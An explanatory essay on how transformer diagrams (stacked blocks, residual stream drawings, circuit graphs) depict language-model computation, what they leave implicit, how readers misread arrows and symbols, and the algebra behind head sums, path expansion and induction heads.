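# What transformer diagrams assume about residual streams, components and arrows

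## What do transformer diagrams depict?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of text and, in language models, predicts how the text continues. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and it is now the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer is a long series of operations on very large matrices, so most explanations rely on a diagram. Boxes stand for groups of operations, and lines or arrows show where the results go.

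These diagrams follow few shared rules. *A Framework for Improving Scholarly Neural Network Diagrams* (2020) contrasts them with equations and code, whose notation is largely fixed. In *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models*, Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021) found arrows in every diagram they surveyed but little other consistency. Some diagrams emphasized the operations, while others emphasized the shape of the data, a worked example, or whatever part of the design was new. A reader needs some knowledge of the underlying network to judge what a diagram leaves out.

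### One token's path through the network

Most language models are "decoder-only" transformers. They keep only the decoder half of the 2017 translation design and predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of estimating how likely "fish" is to follow "Thanks for all the".

Each of the four tokens has a number in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one vector for every vocabulary entry, and the network looks up the vector for each token. The vector had 512 entries in the 2017 network and can have tens of thousands in large models. Some networks also add a vector that encodes the token's position, while others handle position inside the attention layers. The result is the starting value of the residual stream: the vector kept for each token position, to which every attention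 layer and MLP layer adds its output. The example has four such vectors, side by side. (Some authors use "the residual stream" for one of them and some for the whole set.)

Attention layers and MLP layers then alternate. If x_i is the residual stream after i layers, counting both types, each step is

x_{i+1} = x_i + layer(x_i)

A layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. Papers usually describe this as the layer "reading from" the stream, which means multiplying the vector by a matrix, and "writing to" it, which means adding the result.

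Information moves between positions only in the attention layers. In the example, the vector at "the" can take in information from "Thanks", "for" and "all", but a mask blocks anything from later positions. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, each of which copies transformed information from some positions to others. The 2017 network had eight heads per layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research discussed below, has twelve layers with twelve heads each.

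An MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layer, which many diagrams label "feedforward", transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights at every position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (2,048 in the 2017 network), then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, such as replacing negative values with zero. These numbers are the layer's neurons. A second matrix then brings the list back to the original length. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, though some diagrams show them as one small box or leave them out.

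After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If "fish" has the highest logit, it is the most probable next token.

The update formula doesn't explicitly show normalization, which rescales a vector by a quantity computed from all its entries. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and other models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, modern models normalize the input to each layer, so layer(x_i) can be taken to include normalization. The 2017 network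 instead normalized after the addition.

### What one attention head computes

For a single head, let the subscripts count token positions rather than layers. The head's output at position t is

h_t = Σ_{s ≤ t} A_{t,s} W_OV x_s

In words, the head takes the vector x_s at each position s up to and including t, multiplies it by the matrix W_OV, and forms a weighted sum. The attention weights A_{t,s} are positive and sum to one over s. They come from a second matrix:

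A_{t,s} = softmax_s( x_tᵀ W_QK x_s / √d_head )

The head contains two maps. W_QK compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each available position, which determines the head's attention weights. W_OV determines what the head moves from the positions it attends to. Changing W_OV while keeping W_QK would change what this head adds to the residual stream without changing its attention weights.

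Program code contains four smaller matrices instead of these two. Three produce "queries", "keys" and "values" of length d_head, and the fourth expands the result back to full length. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) multiplied them in pairs, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V, because the products show the division of labour more clearly. They note that running a model this way would be very inefficient. In the 2017 network, W_OV would be a 512 by 512 matrix, but everything passes through a value vector of length 64, so the head can read at most 64 independent directions of the residual stream and add to at most 64. Each set of directions spans a subspace.

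In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined both maps in GPT-2 small. They studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and found three heads in late layers that, at the final position, put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. W_QK determines where that attention goes. To examine W_OV separately, they took the residual stream at a name's position early in the network and multiplied it by a head's W_OV and then by the unembedding matrix, as if the head had put all its attention there. For each of the three heads, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, which indicates that these heads copy the name they attend to.

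### Three kinds of drawing

The stacked block diagram comes from Vaswani and colleagues' 2017 paper. It has two columns of boxes, an encoder for the source sentence on the left and a decoder for the translation on the right. Each column shows a single layer, and a label marks it as repeating (six times in the paper). Text enters at the bottom and probabilities leave at the top. A thin line loops around each box and rejoins the main path at a box marked "Add & Norm". The paper was meant to present a new translation architecture, and the diagram gives the order of operations needed to build it.

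Elhage and colleagues drew the residual stream version for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer a trained network into steps that a person can follow. They wanted the representation that is easiest to reason about, even where it departs from efficient code. In their drawing, the thin loop becomes the main line and runs straight from embedding to unembedding. The attention heads and MLP layers sit beside it, each with one branch leaving the line and another rejoining it at a plus sign. Jurafsky and Martin have adopted this picture in their textbook as the clearer way to visualize a transformer. The networks that Elhage and colleagues analysed with it were small, with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They left out MLP layers because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

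The third kind, the circuit graph, depicts a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. The nodes are components and the arrows are connections, though the exact meaning of an arrow varies from paper to paper. Wang and colleagues' graph for the "Mary" task has 26 attention heads in seven groups. It lists the tokens down the left side, and its arrows show which positions each head takes information from and which it adds its output to.

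Researchers decide what belongs in a circuit by interfering with the network, commonly through ablation or patching. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with an average. Wang and colleagues preferred averages, since zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual level of the output. Patching replaces an activation (any intermediate value in the computation) with its value from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving some activations, and inserting them while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the inserted activations carried information about the landmark. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, patching isolates the effect of that difference, whereas ablation removes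 whatever the component contributed.

Researchers choose what counts as a node in a circuit graph before they look for the circuit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list several options: whole heads and MLP layers, separate queries, keys and values, individual neurons, or a separate copy of each component at every token position. They also automated the search for connections. One of their tests used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Starting from a graph of the model with about 32,000 connections, their algorithm kept 68, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. A published circuit graph is thus a small part of a much larger graph, whose size depends on the initial choice of nodes.

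### Implicit commitments

Each of these diagrams can mislead a reader who uses it for a purpose it was not made for. An implicit commitment is something that must be true of the network for a diagram to be a good guide to it, but that appears in neither the diagram nor the caption. For instance, the graph for the "Mary" task contains only attention heads, so someone who takes it for the whole mechanism is assuming that the MLP layers do nothing essential. In a preliminary check, Wang and colleagues found that the model could still do the task after they removed any single MLP layer other than the first, but failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. The graph is better read as showing what the heads do while the MLP layers keep running. Their paper explains this limit in the text, but a reader who sees only the graph would not know about it.

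We can sort the content of a diagram into four kinds, because its commitments differ in how one would check them. The first is drawing convention, an arbitrary choice that claims nothing about the network. For example, Vaswani and colleagues put the input at the bottom of the page, while Wang and colleagues put it on the left.

A redrawing of a transformer diagram is an exact identity if it describes a computation that gives the same output as the original for every input. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) concatenates the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplies the result by one large matrix. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) splits that matrix into one block per head, multiplies each head's output by its block, and adds the results. Algebra shows that the two methods agree for any weights, so no experiment is needed.

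A simplification leaves a known part of the computation out of the drawing or holds it fixed. The part left out is usually normalization. Elhage and colleagues ignored it in their main analysis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey of the field, still drops it from its equations "for simplicity". Researchers often hold attention weights fixed by recording them in a first run and reusing them in a second, which makes the rest of an attention-only network much easier to analyse. Whether a simplification is acceptable depends on the question being studied and on how much the omitted or fixed part varies from input to input.

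The last kind is the empirical claim, which a diagram can suggest but only experiments on trained networks can confirm. A single line running past every layer suggests that what an early layer adds remains usable by much later layers. The architecture allows this but does not guarantee it, since any layer in between can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some heads and neurons do this.

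The same drawing of the residual stream can be exact for one network and a simplification for another. In a model that normalizes at the start of each layer, an unbroken line with plus signs along it is exact, because only addition happens on the main path between the embedding and the final normalization. In the 2017 transformer, normalization acts on the main path after every addition, so the same unbroken line would be a simplification.

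## What must a newcomer learn before reading these diagrams?

Most transformer diagrams have no key, so readers have to work out what the lines, boxes and symbols mean before they can check what a diagram assumes. Experts do this from habit, but newcomers tend to rely on what they know from flowcharts, plumbing or electrical wiring, where similar marks mean other things.

Take the drawing of a single block (one attention layer followed by one MLP layer) in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. A line runs up the page from input to output. Partway up, a branch leaves it, passes through boxes marked "Layer Norm" and "MultiHead Attention", and rejoins it at a plus sign. Further up, another branch does the same through "Layer Norm" and "Feedforward". Suppose the drawing also has the label "N x" beside it, as the 2017 diagram does. A newcomer might read it aloud like this:

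> The sentence comes in at the bottom and splits. One part goes through the attention box, which picks out the important words, and the other takes a shortcut. The parts rejoin at the plus sign. Then the sentence splits again, the feedforward box works on one part, and the parts rejoin. The result goes back to the start, N times.

Every sentence of this contains a mistake, and nothing in the drawing would correct it.

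### Seven reading conventions

Each line carries a whole vector, often thousands of numbers long. A reader used to wiring diagrams may imagine a single signal that is only strong or weak, and wonder how it could hold a word, its position and its context at once. More detailed drawings can mislead readers about the vector's size, because four circles need not mean four numbers. Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2020), in *Understanding scholarly Natural Language Processing system diagrams*, collected nine ways of drawing a vector from the papers of a single conference, including a row of circles, stacked squares and a plain rectangle. In one figure, of a system that comments on chess games, what looks like a stack of four squares stands for 20 layers of data.

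The single column in the block drawing stands for every token position, so for a long document it may represent tens of thousands of identical columns. A reader who misses this may think the whole sentence becomes one vector, or that the tokens of a prompt must pass through the column one after another. "Column" means something different in the 2017 diagram, where the two columns are the encoder and the decoder.

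Only attention moves information between positions, so the attention box is the only one in the block with inputs from other columns. Newcomers may expect the MLP layer to combine words, since it comes after attention and seems to process the result. They may also think a drawing of one column is complete, although its attention box depends on columns that aren't shown. The mask is easy to miss. The 2017 diagram marks one of its attention boxes "Masked". Jurafsky and Martin's block drawing doesn't show the mask, although every attention layer in the language models they describe there has one.

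Where a line forks in these diagrams, the vector is copied, not divided, so both branches carry all of it. A plus sign means that two vectors are added entry by entry. If the main line carries (1, 2) and the attention layer produces (3, 0), the result is (4, 2), which still has two entries. A reader may mistake this for concatenation, which would place the vectors end to end as (1, 2, 3, 0) and keep them separate. With addition, the next layer receives only the sum, and the original vectors can't be recovered from it because many different pairs add up to (4, 2). The notation can add to the confusion. In Jurafsky and Martin's chapter, a plus sign in a figure means addition, while ⊕ in an equation means concatenation. Marshall and colleagues found a published figure that contains the symbol ⊕, with a caption explaining that "+" represents concatenation.

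Some labels name operations and others name data. In the 2017 diagram, "Softmax" is an operation and "Output Probabilities", just above it, is the data it produces. "Input Embedding" could be either the lookup or the resulting vectors. Marshall and colleagues describe published figures that each present the network both as a series of functions and as a series of states of the data. A reader who mistakes data for an operation may count too many layers or look for weights where there are none.

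Newcomers can also misread the labels. "Layer norm" normalizes one token's vector, not a whole layer. The "language modeling head" is the unembedding step at the top of the network and is unrelated to attention heads. In the 2017 diagram, "Outputs (shifted right)" is an input at the bottom. It consists of the words of the translation so far, shifted by one place so that the network learns to predict the next word at each position.

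"N x" means that the network contains N blocks with the same structure and different weights. Blocks repeated up the page are separate layers, each with its own weights, whereas repetition across the page shows token positions, which share weights within a layer. Someone who takes "N x" for a loop would underestimate the number of weights in the 2017 encoder's blocks by a factor of six, and would expect every pass to apply the same computation to the vector. Research on biology diagrams suggests that drawing a process as a loop can strongly affect what readers infer. In a study that NC State (2024) described, 68% to 78% of people who saw a life cycle drawn as a circle thought that offspring have identical traits to their parents, compared with 38% of those who saw it drawn as a line. "N x" is only a label, so its effect may well be weaker.

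Finally, the direction of flow varies. It runs up the page in the 2017 diagram and in Jurafsky and Martin's, which is why people call later layers "higher". Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021) sorted 40 published diagrams into loose classes in *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams*. Those built from coloured circles mostly ran from left to right, while the more mathematical ones often ran upwards. In an upward diagram with several columns, the tokens run from left to right. Someone who reads it like a page of text will start with the prediction, or will mistake the order of the tokens for the order of computation.

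### The same block again

With these conventions in hand, the block reads quite differently. If i is the token position, Jurafsky and Martin's equations for it amount to the following, in slightly simpler notation:

n_i = LayerNorm(x_i)

a_i = Attention(n_i; n_1, …, n_i)

y_i = x_i + a_i

m_i = LayerNorm(y_i)

f_i = MLP(m_i)

h_i = y_i + f_i

Only the line for a_i contains vectors from other positions. Here x_i appears twice, once as the input to normalization and once in the sum, which is the fork in the drawing. With the layer widths of the 2017 network, an informed reader might say:

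At each token position, a vector of 512 numbers arrives from the block below. One copy stays on the main line. Another goes through normalization into the attention layer, which also uses the normalized vectors from all earlier positions and produces 512 numbers. The plus sign adds these to the main line, entry by entry. A copy of the sum goes through normalization into the MLP layer, which expands it to 2,048 numbers and brings it back to 512 without using other positions. The next plus sign adds the result to the main line, and the new vector goes up to the next block, which has the same layout but different weights.

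Hardly any of the extra detail comes from the drawing. The reader has to bring it.

### What the 2017 figures leave out

Knowing the conventions doesn't help when a diagram leaves information out. Abbott (2024), in *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, makes this complaint about the three figures in *Attention Is All You Need*, which show the inside of one attention head, a layer with several heads, and the whole model. Abbott annotated them in colour to mark two omissions: the axes over which the operations act, and the origin of the values called Q, K and V (queries, keys and values).

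An axis is one of the directions in which a table of numbers extends. Suppose a model has produced four tokens of a translation and is attending to a source sentence of seven tokens. Comparing each of the four with each of the seven gives a table of scores with four rows and seven columns. The softmax must work along the rows, so that for each of the four positions, the weights on the seven source tokens sum to one. If a programmer applied it down the columns, the code would still run, but the four weights in each column would sum to one instead. Neither the figure, which only has a box marked "SoftMax", nor the equation in the paper specifies the axis.

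Abbott objects to the matrix multiplications on the same grounds. This objection seems weaker, since anyone who knows that each row of Q and K belongs to one token can work out what the product QKᵀ means, although the softmax would still be ambiguous.

The example also shows that K and V can cover a different number of tokens from Q, a fact Abbott considers essential and poorly communicated. The decoder can therefore draw on a source sentence of any length. The figures give a newcomer no reason to expect a four-by-seven table rather than a square one.

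The letters Q, K and V change meaning from panel to panel. In the panel for a single head, they label three different tables, which the network makes by multiplying its input by three learned matrices. In the panel for the whole attention layer, they label the inputs to those multiplications. In most of the full model's attention boxes, those inputs are three copies of one table. In the box that connects the decoder to the encoder, K and V are copies of the encoder's output, while Q comes from the decoder.

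A reader who applied the meaning "three copies" to the single-head panel would conclude that a head compares the vectors directly, without learned weights. Jurafsky and Martin begin with a similar version of attention as a teaching simplification, then add the weight matrices. Their detailed figure of a head also labels most steps with the shape of the data, such as [1 × d] for a full vector and [1 × d_v] for a value vector. An ordinary drawing can therefore supply much of what Abbott finds missing, though Abbott proposes a new graphical notation.

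Abbott's case study is one expert's analysis, written to motivate that notation, and it includes no test of readers. But it fits wider evidence that papers often leave things out. Abbott cites a 2019 study by Raff, in which only 63.5% of 255 machine learning papers could be reproduced without looking at the original code. That figure concerns whole papers, so it doesn't measure how much of the problem lies in the diagrams. However, 21 of the 40 diagrams in the sample that Marshall and colleagues analysed did not indicate the data's dimensions.

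### How researchers read neural network diagrams

Those 40 diagrams came from a random sample of 114 papers at language processing and machine learning conferences between 2016 and 2018. Directional arrows appeared in 37 of them and dotted arrows in 17. None used an existing formal notation, and no two made the same set of visual choices. Only one person classified the diagrams, and many of the papers predate transformers. The study acknowledges that it did not show the variety to be a problem, which would require asking readers.

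For *An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams* (2025), Marshall, Freitas and Jay interviewed 12 people in late 2019, for about an hour each. The participants all read research on language processing or computer vision, and most were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The interviewers had collected 120 diagrams, 20 from each of six conferences, and sorted them into six visual styles. Each participant commented on one example of each style.

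Participants disagreed about whether the number of circles in a row meant anything. Five doubted that it did, while two took it literally, one of them saying, "If you have four, it means you have four". One of the doubters and some others said they did not know or would have to check the paper. Participants also disagreed about where to start. One found a diagram easy to follow because of its "clear arrows and guidelines", but another complained that the same diagram lacked direction. Unexplained symbols frustrated nine participants, and several couldn't tell whether a change of colour meant anything.

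The participants wanted different things from a diagram, too. In a card-sorting exercise, they chose the most important uses from cards such as "memory aid" and "comparing to other systems". Eight chose "understanding how the system works", but no other use got more than five votes. Their agreement score was 0.12 for which uses mattered most and 0.09 for which of the six diagrams they liked, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

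Three of the 12 said they look at the diagram before reading the text, and one of them looks at it even before the abstract. These readers could easily miss a limit that appears only in the text, like the one on the "Mary" graph.

The interviews are better evidence that readers disagree about the diagrams than that they misread them. Marshall and colleagues chose not to check whether participants' interpretations were correct, because they wanted participants to feel at ease. They also showed the diagrams without the accompanying papers, which would have settled some of the questions. All 12 participants knew members of the research team, and the researchers say that the findings cannot be generalised.

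They derived 12 guidelines from the interviews. These include using only one type of arrow for the flow of information, showing the input and output of the whole system, reserving colour for grouping, and being specific ("BERT", the name of a particular model, is better than "embedding"). Authors should also remember that some people will look at the diagram without the text, and that if they draw four of something, some readers will think there are exactly four.

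Ten researchers then tried the guidelines on diagrams of their own systems, and seven revised their diagrams. Each participant looked at four other people's systems. For each system, they saw either the original or the revised diagram first and wrote down how the system worked. After seeing the other version, they said which one they preferred. The person who had drawn the diagram scored each explanation.

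The seven revised diagrams received 28 judgements. Readers preferred the revision in 14, the original in 10, and neither in 4, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the study's estimate, reliably detecting an effect of this size would take about 230 judgements with a clear preference. That calculation uses nine preferences for the originals, although the study's table lists ten. Nine of the ten participants recommended the guidelines, which suggests that they found the guidelines sensible but is weak evidence that the diagrams became easier to understand.

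The explanations could have been better evidence, because readers had to show what they had understood. Readers who rated a diagram highly tended to write explanations that its author scored well overall and considered complete, but their ratings had no significant association with whether the explanation was correct. So a reader can like a diagram and still misunderstand it. The scores also look unreliable, since one author gave good marks to four explanations that all said "I do not understand".

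Some revisions may even have made the diagrams worse. Readers preferred the original versions of two diagrams, and Marshall and colleagues suspected that the authors had misinterpreted the guideline about arrows when revising them. The researchers later dropped that guideline, along with those about precision and following existing conventions. Nothing in the study suggests that readers had stopped misjudging the number of circles, so the warning about precision still seems worth keeping in mind.

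For their last piece of evidence, they scored 119 neural network diagrams from a 2017 language processing conference against the 12 guidelines and compared the scores with the papers' citations three years later. Papers whose diagrams followed at least ten guidelines tended to be cited more. Only two individual guidelines correlated significantly with citations: being specific, and making the diagram understandable on its own. In the most-cited quarter, 14 of 30 papers used more than one type of arrow, so breaking the arrow guideline evidently had not limited their citations much.

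They also asked three designers and three doctoral students in computer science to look at the ten most-cited and ten least-cited diagrams and guess which group each belonged to. The designers were right half the time, no better than chance, and the students 60% to 70% of the time. Sorting the diagrams by how well they followed the guidelines was right 80% of the time. But those 20 diagrams came from the same collection in which the correlation had appeared, so this result adds little independent support. The correlation may also exist because careful authors produce both better research and better diagrams. And citation counts don't measure whether readers understood the figure.

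Asking readers questions that have right answers is a more direct test. Marshall and colleagues describe one such test by the developers of Net2Vis, a tool that draws convolutional networks (a design common in image recognition). Ten researchers with limited experience answered eight questions, such as how many convolutional layers a network had and what size its input was. They were more accurate with Net2Vis drawings than with those from TensorBoard, a standard tool, but there was no significant difference between Net2Vis drawings and the figures in the original papers.

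None of these studies tested whether people understand transformer diagrams, so the mistakes listed above are predictions of what a newcomer might get wrong, based on what the drawings omit. We don't know how common each mistake is. It would be easy to test this, for example by asking readers which boxes combine information from different words, or whether the blocks under an "N x" share their weights.

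### How people read arrows

Arrows are the most common mark in these diagrams, and psychologists and biology educators have studied them directly. In *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*, Heiser and Tversky (2006) asked students to describe a diagram of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system. Some diagrams had arrows marking the order of operation, and the others were identical but had no arrows. The researchers counted the students' statements about structure (what the parts are and where they sit) and function (what the parts do and what results).

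The 33 students who saw arrows made an average of 2.24 functional statements and 0.52 structural ones. The 34 who saw no arrows averaged 1.26 functional statements and 1.65 structural ones. Adding arrows thus led students to write more about the process and less about the parts.

The effect also held in reverse in another experiment, where students read a description of one of the systems and drew it. Of the 93 who read about how it worked, 62 used arrows to show the direction of operation, compared with 16 of the 103 who read about its structure. People seem to expect arrows to show what happens. If this carries over to neural networks, readers will tend to assume an arrow between two components means that one acts on the other, even where the author meant only that the two are connected. The brake and pump diagrams did not test for this error, because their arrows matched how the machines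 work.

An arrow alone doesn't show what kind of process it stands for. Kang and Tversky (2016), in *From hands to minds*, note that arrows can label a part or indicate sequence, movement, causation or invisible forces, and that many scientific diagrams mix these uses without explanation. Wright, Cardenas and colleagues (2018), in *Arrows in Biology*, found arrows in 632 of the 1,214 figures in an introductory biology textbook, with little correlation between an arrow's style and its meaning. A closer study of 230 arrows in another textbook gave the same result.

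Wright and colleagues interviewed undergraduates, who found the arrows in selected figures confusing and often missed the intended message. The researchers also ran an online survey that showed people different styles of arrow without context. Few styles meant anything to the participants, and illustrators did not always use those few in the way students expected. A dotted or coloured arrow in a transformer diagram therefore probably needs a key.

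Readers can misinterpret even a familiar arrow. Biologists write "DNA → RNA" to mean that a cell uses DNA as a template for making RNA, which leaves the DNA in place. Wright, Fisk and Newman (2014), in *DNA → RNA*, found that students with a weak grasp of this process read other meanings into the arrow, such as DNA turning into RNA. They concluded that teaching with this notation can be counterproductive unless the teacher explains what the arrow means. Newcomers can misread the arrow from the residual stream into an attention layer in much the same way. The layer computes something from the vector, but the vector continues unchanged along the main line until the next plus sign.

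## Do the stacked drawing and the residual stream drawing show the same network?

Both drawings can describe the same network exactly. The stacked drawing shows an attention layer as one box, while the residual stream drawing shows separate heads that each add a vector to the main line. A short algebraic proof shows that the computations they describe give the same output for every input if normalization sits in the same place in both. Elhage and colleagues extended this algebra to split small networks into separate paths from input to output, but they had to leave out or hold fixed parts of the computation that change with every input in a real network.

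### Concatenating heads and adding them up

In code, each head in a layer produces a short result vector, the weighted sum of its value vectors. The layer joins these results end to end and multiplies the combined vector by one output matrix, W_O.

Take a layer with two heads and a residual stream with only two entries. At some token position, the heads' results are r_1 = (1, 2) and r_2 = (3, 1). W_O has two rows, (1, 0, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 0, 2). The joined vector is (1, 2, 3, 1), so the layer's output is

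first entry: 1·1 + 0·2 + 2·3 + 1·1 = 8

second entry: 3·1 + 1·2 + 0·3 + 2·1 = 7

The first two columns of W_O multiply only the first head's numbers, and the last two multiply only the second head's, so we can split the matrix into left and right halves. The left half, with rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), turns r_1 into (1, 5). The right half, with rows (2, 1) and (0, 2), turns r_2 into (7, 2). Adding the two results gives (8, 7) again.

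For any number of heads, if W_O^h is the block of columns that belongs to head h, the layer's output is

W_O [r_1, r_2, …] = Σ_h W_O^h r_h

This holds for any weights and any input. The softmax inside each head doesn't change this, because it is applied before the head produces its result. Programmers prefer the concatenated version because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

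MLP layers can be split the same way. *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026), a blog post, derives this by giving each neuron its own column of the layer's second matrix, which makes the layer's output a sum with one term per neuron. An MLP layer in the 2017 network would have 2,048 terms. A drawing with 2,048 small boxes would be as exact as one with a single box, so we can't use exactness to decide which boxes are the network's natural parts.

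The identity requires the step after concatenation to be a plain matrix multiplication. *Foundation Transformers* (2022) introduced the Magneto architecture, which applies a LayerNorm to the concatenated head results before multiplying by W_O. The LayerNorm's divisor depends on every head's result, so changing one head also changes what the others add to the residual stream. Drawing Magneto with independent heads along a line would therefore be a simplification.

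### From stages to a sum

The next step is to unroll the residual updates. Let f_1, f_2 and so on be the layers, each including the normalization at its start, so that x_i = x_{i−1} + f_i(x_{i−1}). Substituting each step into the next gives, for three layers,

x_3 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + f_3(x_2)

This is an exact identity whatever the functions are. Combined with the sum over heads, it means the final vector in GPT-2 small is the starting vector plus 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and some constant terms.

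The terms are separate, but the second depends on the first because x_1 already contains the output of f_1. Suppose the stream holds a single number, with x_0 = 1, f_1(x) = x and f_2(x) = x². The first layer adds 1, which brings the stream to 2, and the second adds 4, for a total of 6. Without the first layer, the second layer receives 1 and adds only 1, for a total of 2. The first layer's direct effect (its influence along one connection with all other routes held fixed) is therefore 1, the size of its own term, while its total effect (its influence along all routes together) is 4.

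The two drawings suggest different theories of the same arithmetic. Readers of the stacked drawing tend to imagine successive stages, each turning the whole result so far into something better, while readers of the residual stream drawing tend to imagine many small additions. The first group would expect removing a stage to ruin everything after it, and the second would expect to lose only the missing addition. The formula is compatible with both theories because it doesn't limit how strongly f_2 depends on the output of f_1.

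*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), published a year before the transformer appeared, uses two drawings for image recognition networks whose modules each add their output to a running total. One is the usual stacked drawing. The other is an "unravelled" drawing, which shows a separate route for every choice of which modules to pass through and which to skip. Three modules give eight routes, and n modules give 2^n.

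However, their equation for three modules has only four terms. These are the terms of the formula for x_3 above, with x_1 and x_2 written out in full, so the second module's term becomes f_2(x_0 + f_1(x_0)). Splitting the last two terms further would require f(a + b) to equal f(a) + f(b), which is generally false for nonlinear functions. The eight routes are paths data can take through the network, but they don't correspond to eight quantities that add up to the output.

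Veit and colleagues therefore needed experiments to support the theory their drawing suggested, that the network behaves like a large collection of shallow networks. They trained a 110-layer network with 54 modules and then deleted modules without retraining. Deleting any single module made no noticeable difference, unless it was one of the few that shrink the image. In VGG, an older design with only one route through it, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance. Deleting ten modules leaves one route in 1,024 (the paper mistakenly gives a factor of about a million), yet the error rate stayed around 0.2.

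These results support the view that layers make small additions rather than act as successive stages, at least in image networks of that kind. In the same work, most of the training signal came through routes of 10 to 34 layers. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes the unravelled view as a pivotal contribution that later researchers have tried to make more mathematically rigorous. Whether transformers behave the same way has to be tested separately.

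### Virtual weights

In the residual stream drawing, no line runs directly from an early layer to a later one, but we can calculate how strongly one would affect the other through the stream. For example, in a stream with two entries, a neuron in layer 2 might add its value times (2, 1), and a neuron in layer 9 might multiply the entries by (1, 1) and sum them. The early neuron would then contribute to the later one's input with a weight of 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. If the later neuron used (1, −2) instead, the weight would be 0, and the early neuron would have no direct effect on it.

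The 3 isn't stored anywhere in the network, so Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual weight. For whole layers, the virtual weights are the later layer's input weight matrix times the earlier layer's output weight matrix. The layers in between don't change this product, because they only add to the stream. Rotating the stream's coordinates, along with every matrix that reads or writes them, wouldn't change it either.

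Every pair of layers has virtual weights, so a drawing of all these connections would need a line between every pair. Some lines would stand for large weights and others for weights near zero, a difference researchers try to measure with composition scores.

### Counting the paths

Path expansion applies the same multiplication to the whole network. It works fully only if every step is linear, so Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers and normalization and held the attention weights fixed. With fixed weights, each head is a linear map that mixes positions in set proportions and multiplies by W_OV.

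Write H_1 for the combined effect of the heads in the first layer and H_2 for those in the second. Each layer keeps what was there and adds to it, so a two-layer network computes

logits = W_U (1 + H_2)(1 + H_1) x_0 = W_U (1 + H_1 + H_2 + H_2 H_1) x_0

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and the 1 stands for the line that runs past the heads. With 12 heads per layer, H_1 and H_2 are each a sum of 12 terms, and H_2 H_1 is a sum of 12 × 12. That makes 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths.

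One path runs directly from the embedding to the unembedding. It involves no attention, so it depends only on the current token and can only help predict which tokens tend to follow it, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". Another 24 paths pass through one head each. The other 144 go through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head, and Elhage and colleagues call these pairs virtual attention heads. Each pair has its own attention pattern, the product of the two heads' patterns, and its own W_OV. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the pair moves information from two tokens back.

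A path can exist in the algebra but contribute very little. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measured how much pairs of heads, one from each layer, contributed in a two-layer network. The first run recorded all the attention weights. The second run forced the heads to use those weights and saved each head's output, but added zeros to the stream instead, so only the direct path was active. The third run added the saved outputs, which brought in the paths through one head, and each further run allowed paths through one more head. The 144 pairs reduced the network's prediction error very little.

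"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests that pairs of attention heads might matter more in larger networks because there are far more of them. A twelve-layer network with 12 heads per layer would have 13^12 paths, or about 23 trillion. Nobody could examine that many one by one, so expanding a network into paths is mainly useful for small networks or for a few chosen paths in large ones.

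### What path expansion holds fixed

Reusing recorded attention weights on the same text doesn't change the output. In an attention-only network without normalization, the 169 terms therefore add up exactly to the real logits. The assumption matters when someone removes a path or changes a word and expects the rest to stay the same.

Induction heads, the best-known finding from these small networks, show the danger. An induction head continues text that has appeared before. If "Mr Dursley" occurs early in a passage, then at the next "Mr" the head attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit. It can find "Dursley" only because a head in the layer below has copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" also contains information about the "Mr" before it.

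Suppose there are only two positions to attend to, and the earlier head raises the attention score of the correct one from 0 to 3 while the other stays at 0. The softmax then gives the correct position a weight of 0.95. Without the earlier head, the scores are tied and the weight drops to 0.5. But if we reuse the recorded weights, the weight stays at 0.95 after we remove the earlier head. The induction head depends on the earlier head, but anyone relying on the 169 terms would conclude that the earlier head hardly matters.

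Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by expanding the attention scores in a separate sum. We can use that expansion to see what went into a score, and the expansion of the logits to see what the network did with the resulting weights. We can't merge the two into one list of paths because the softmax lies between them.

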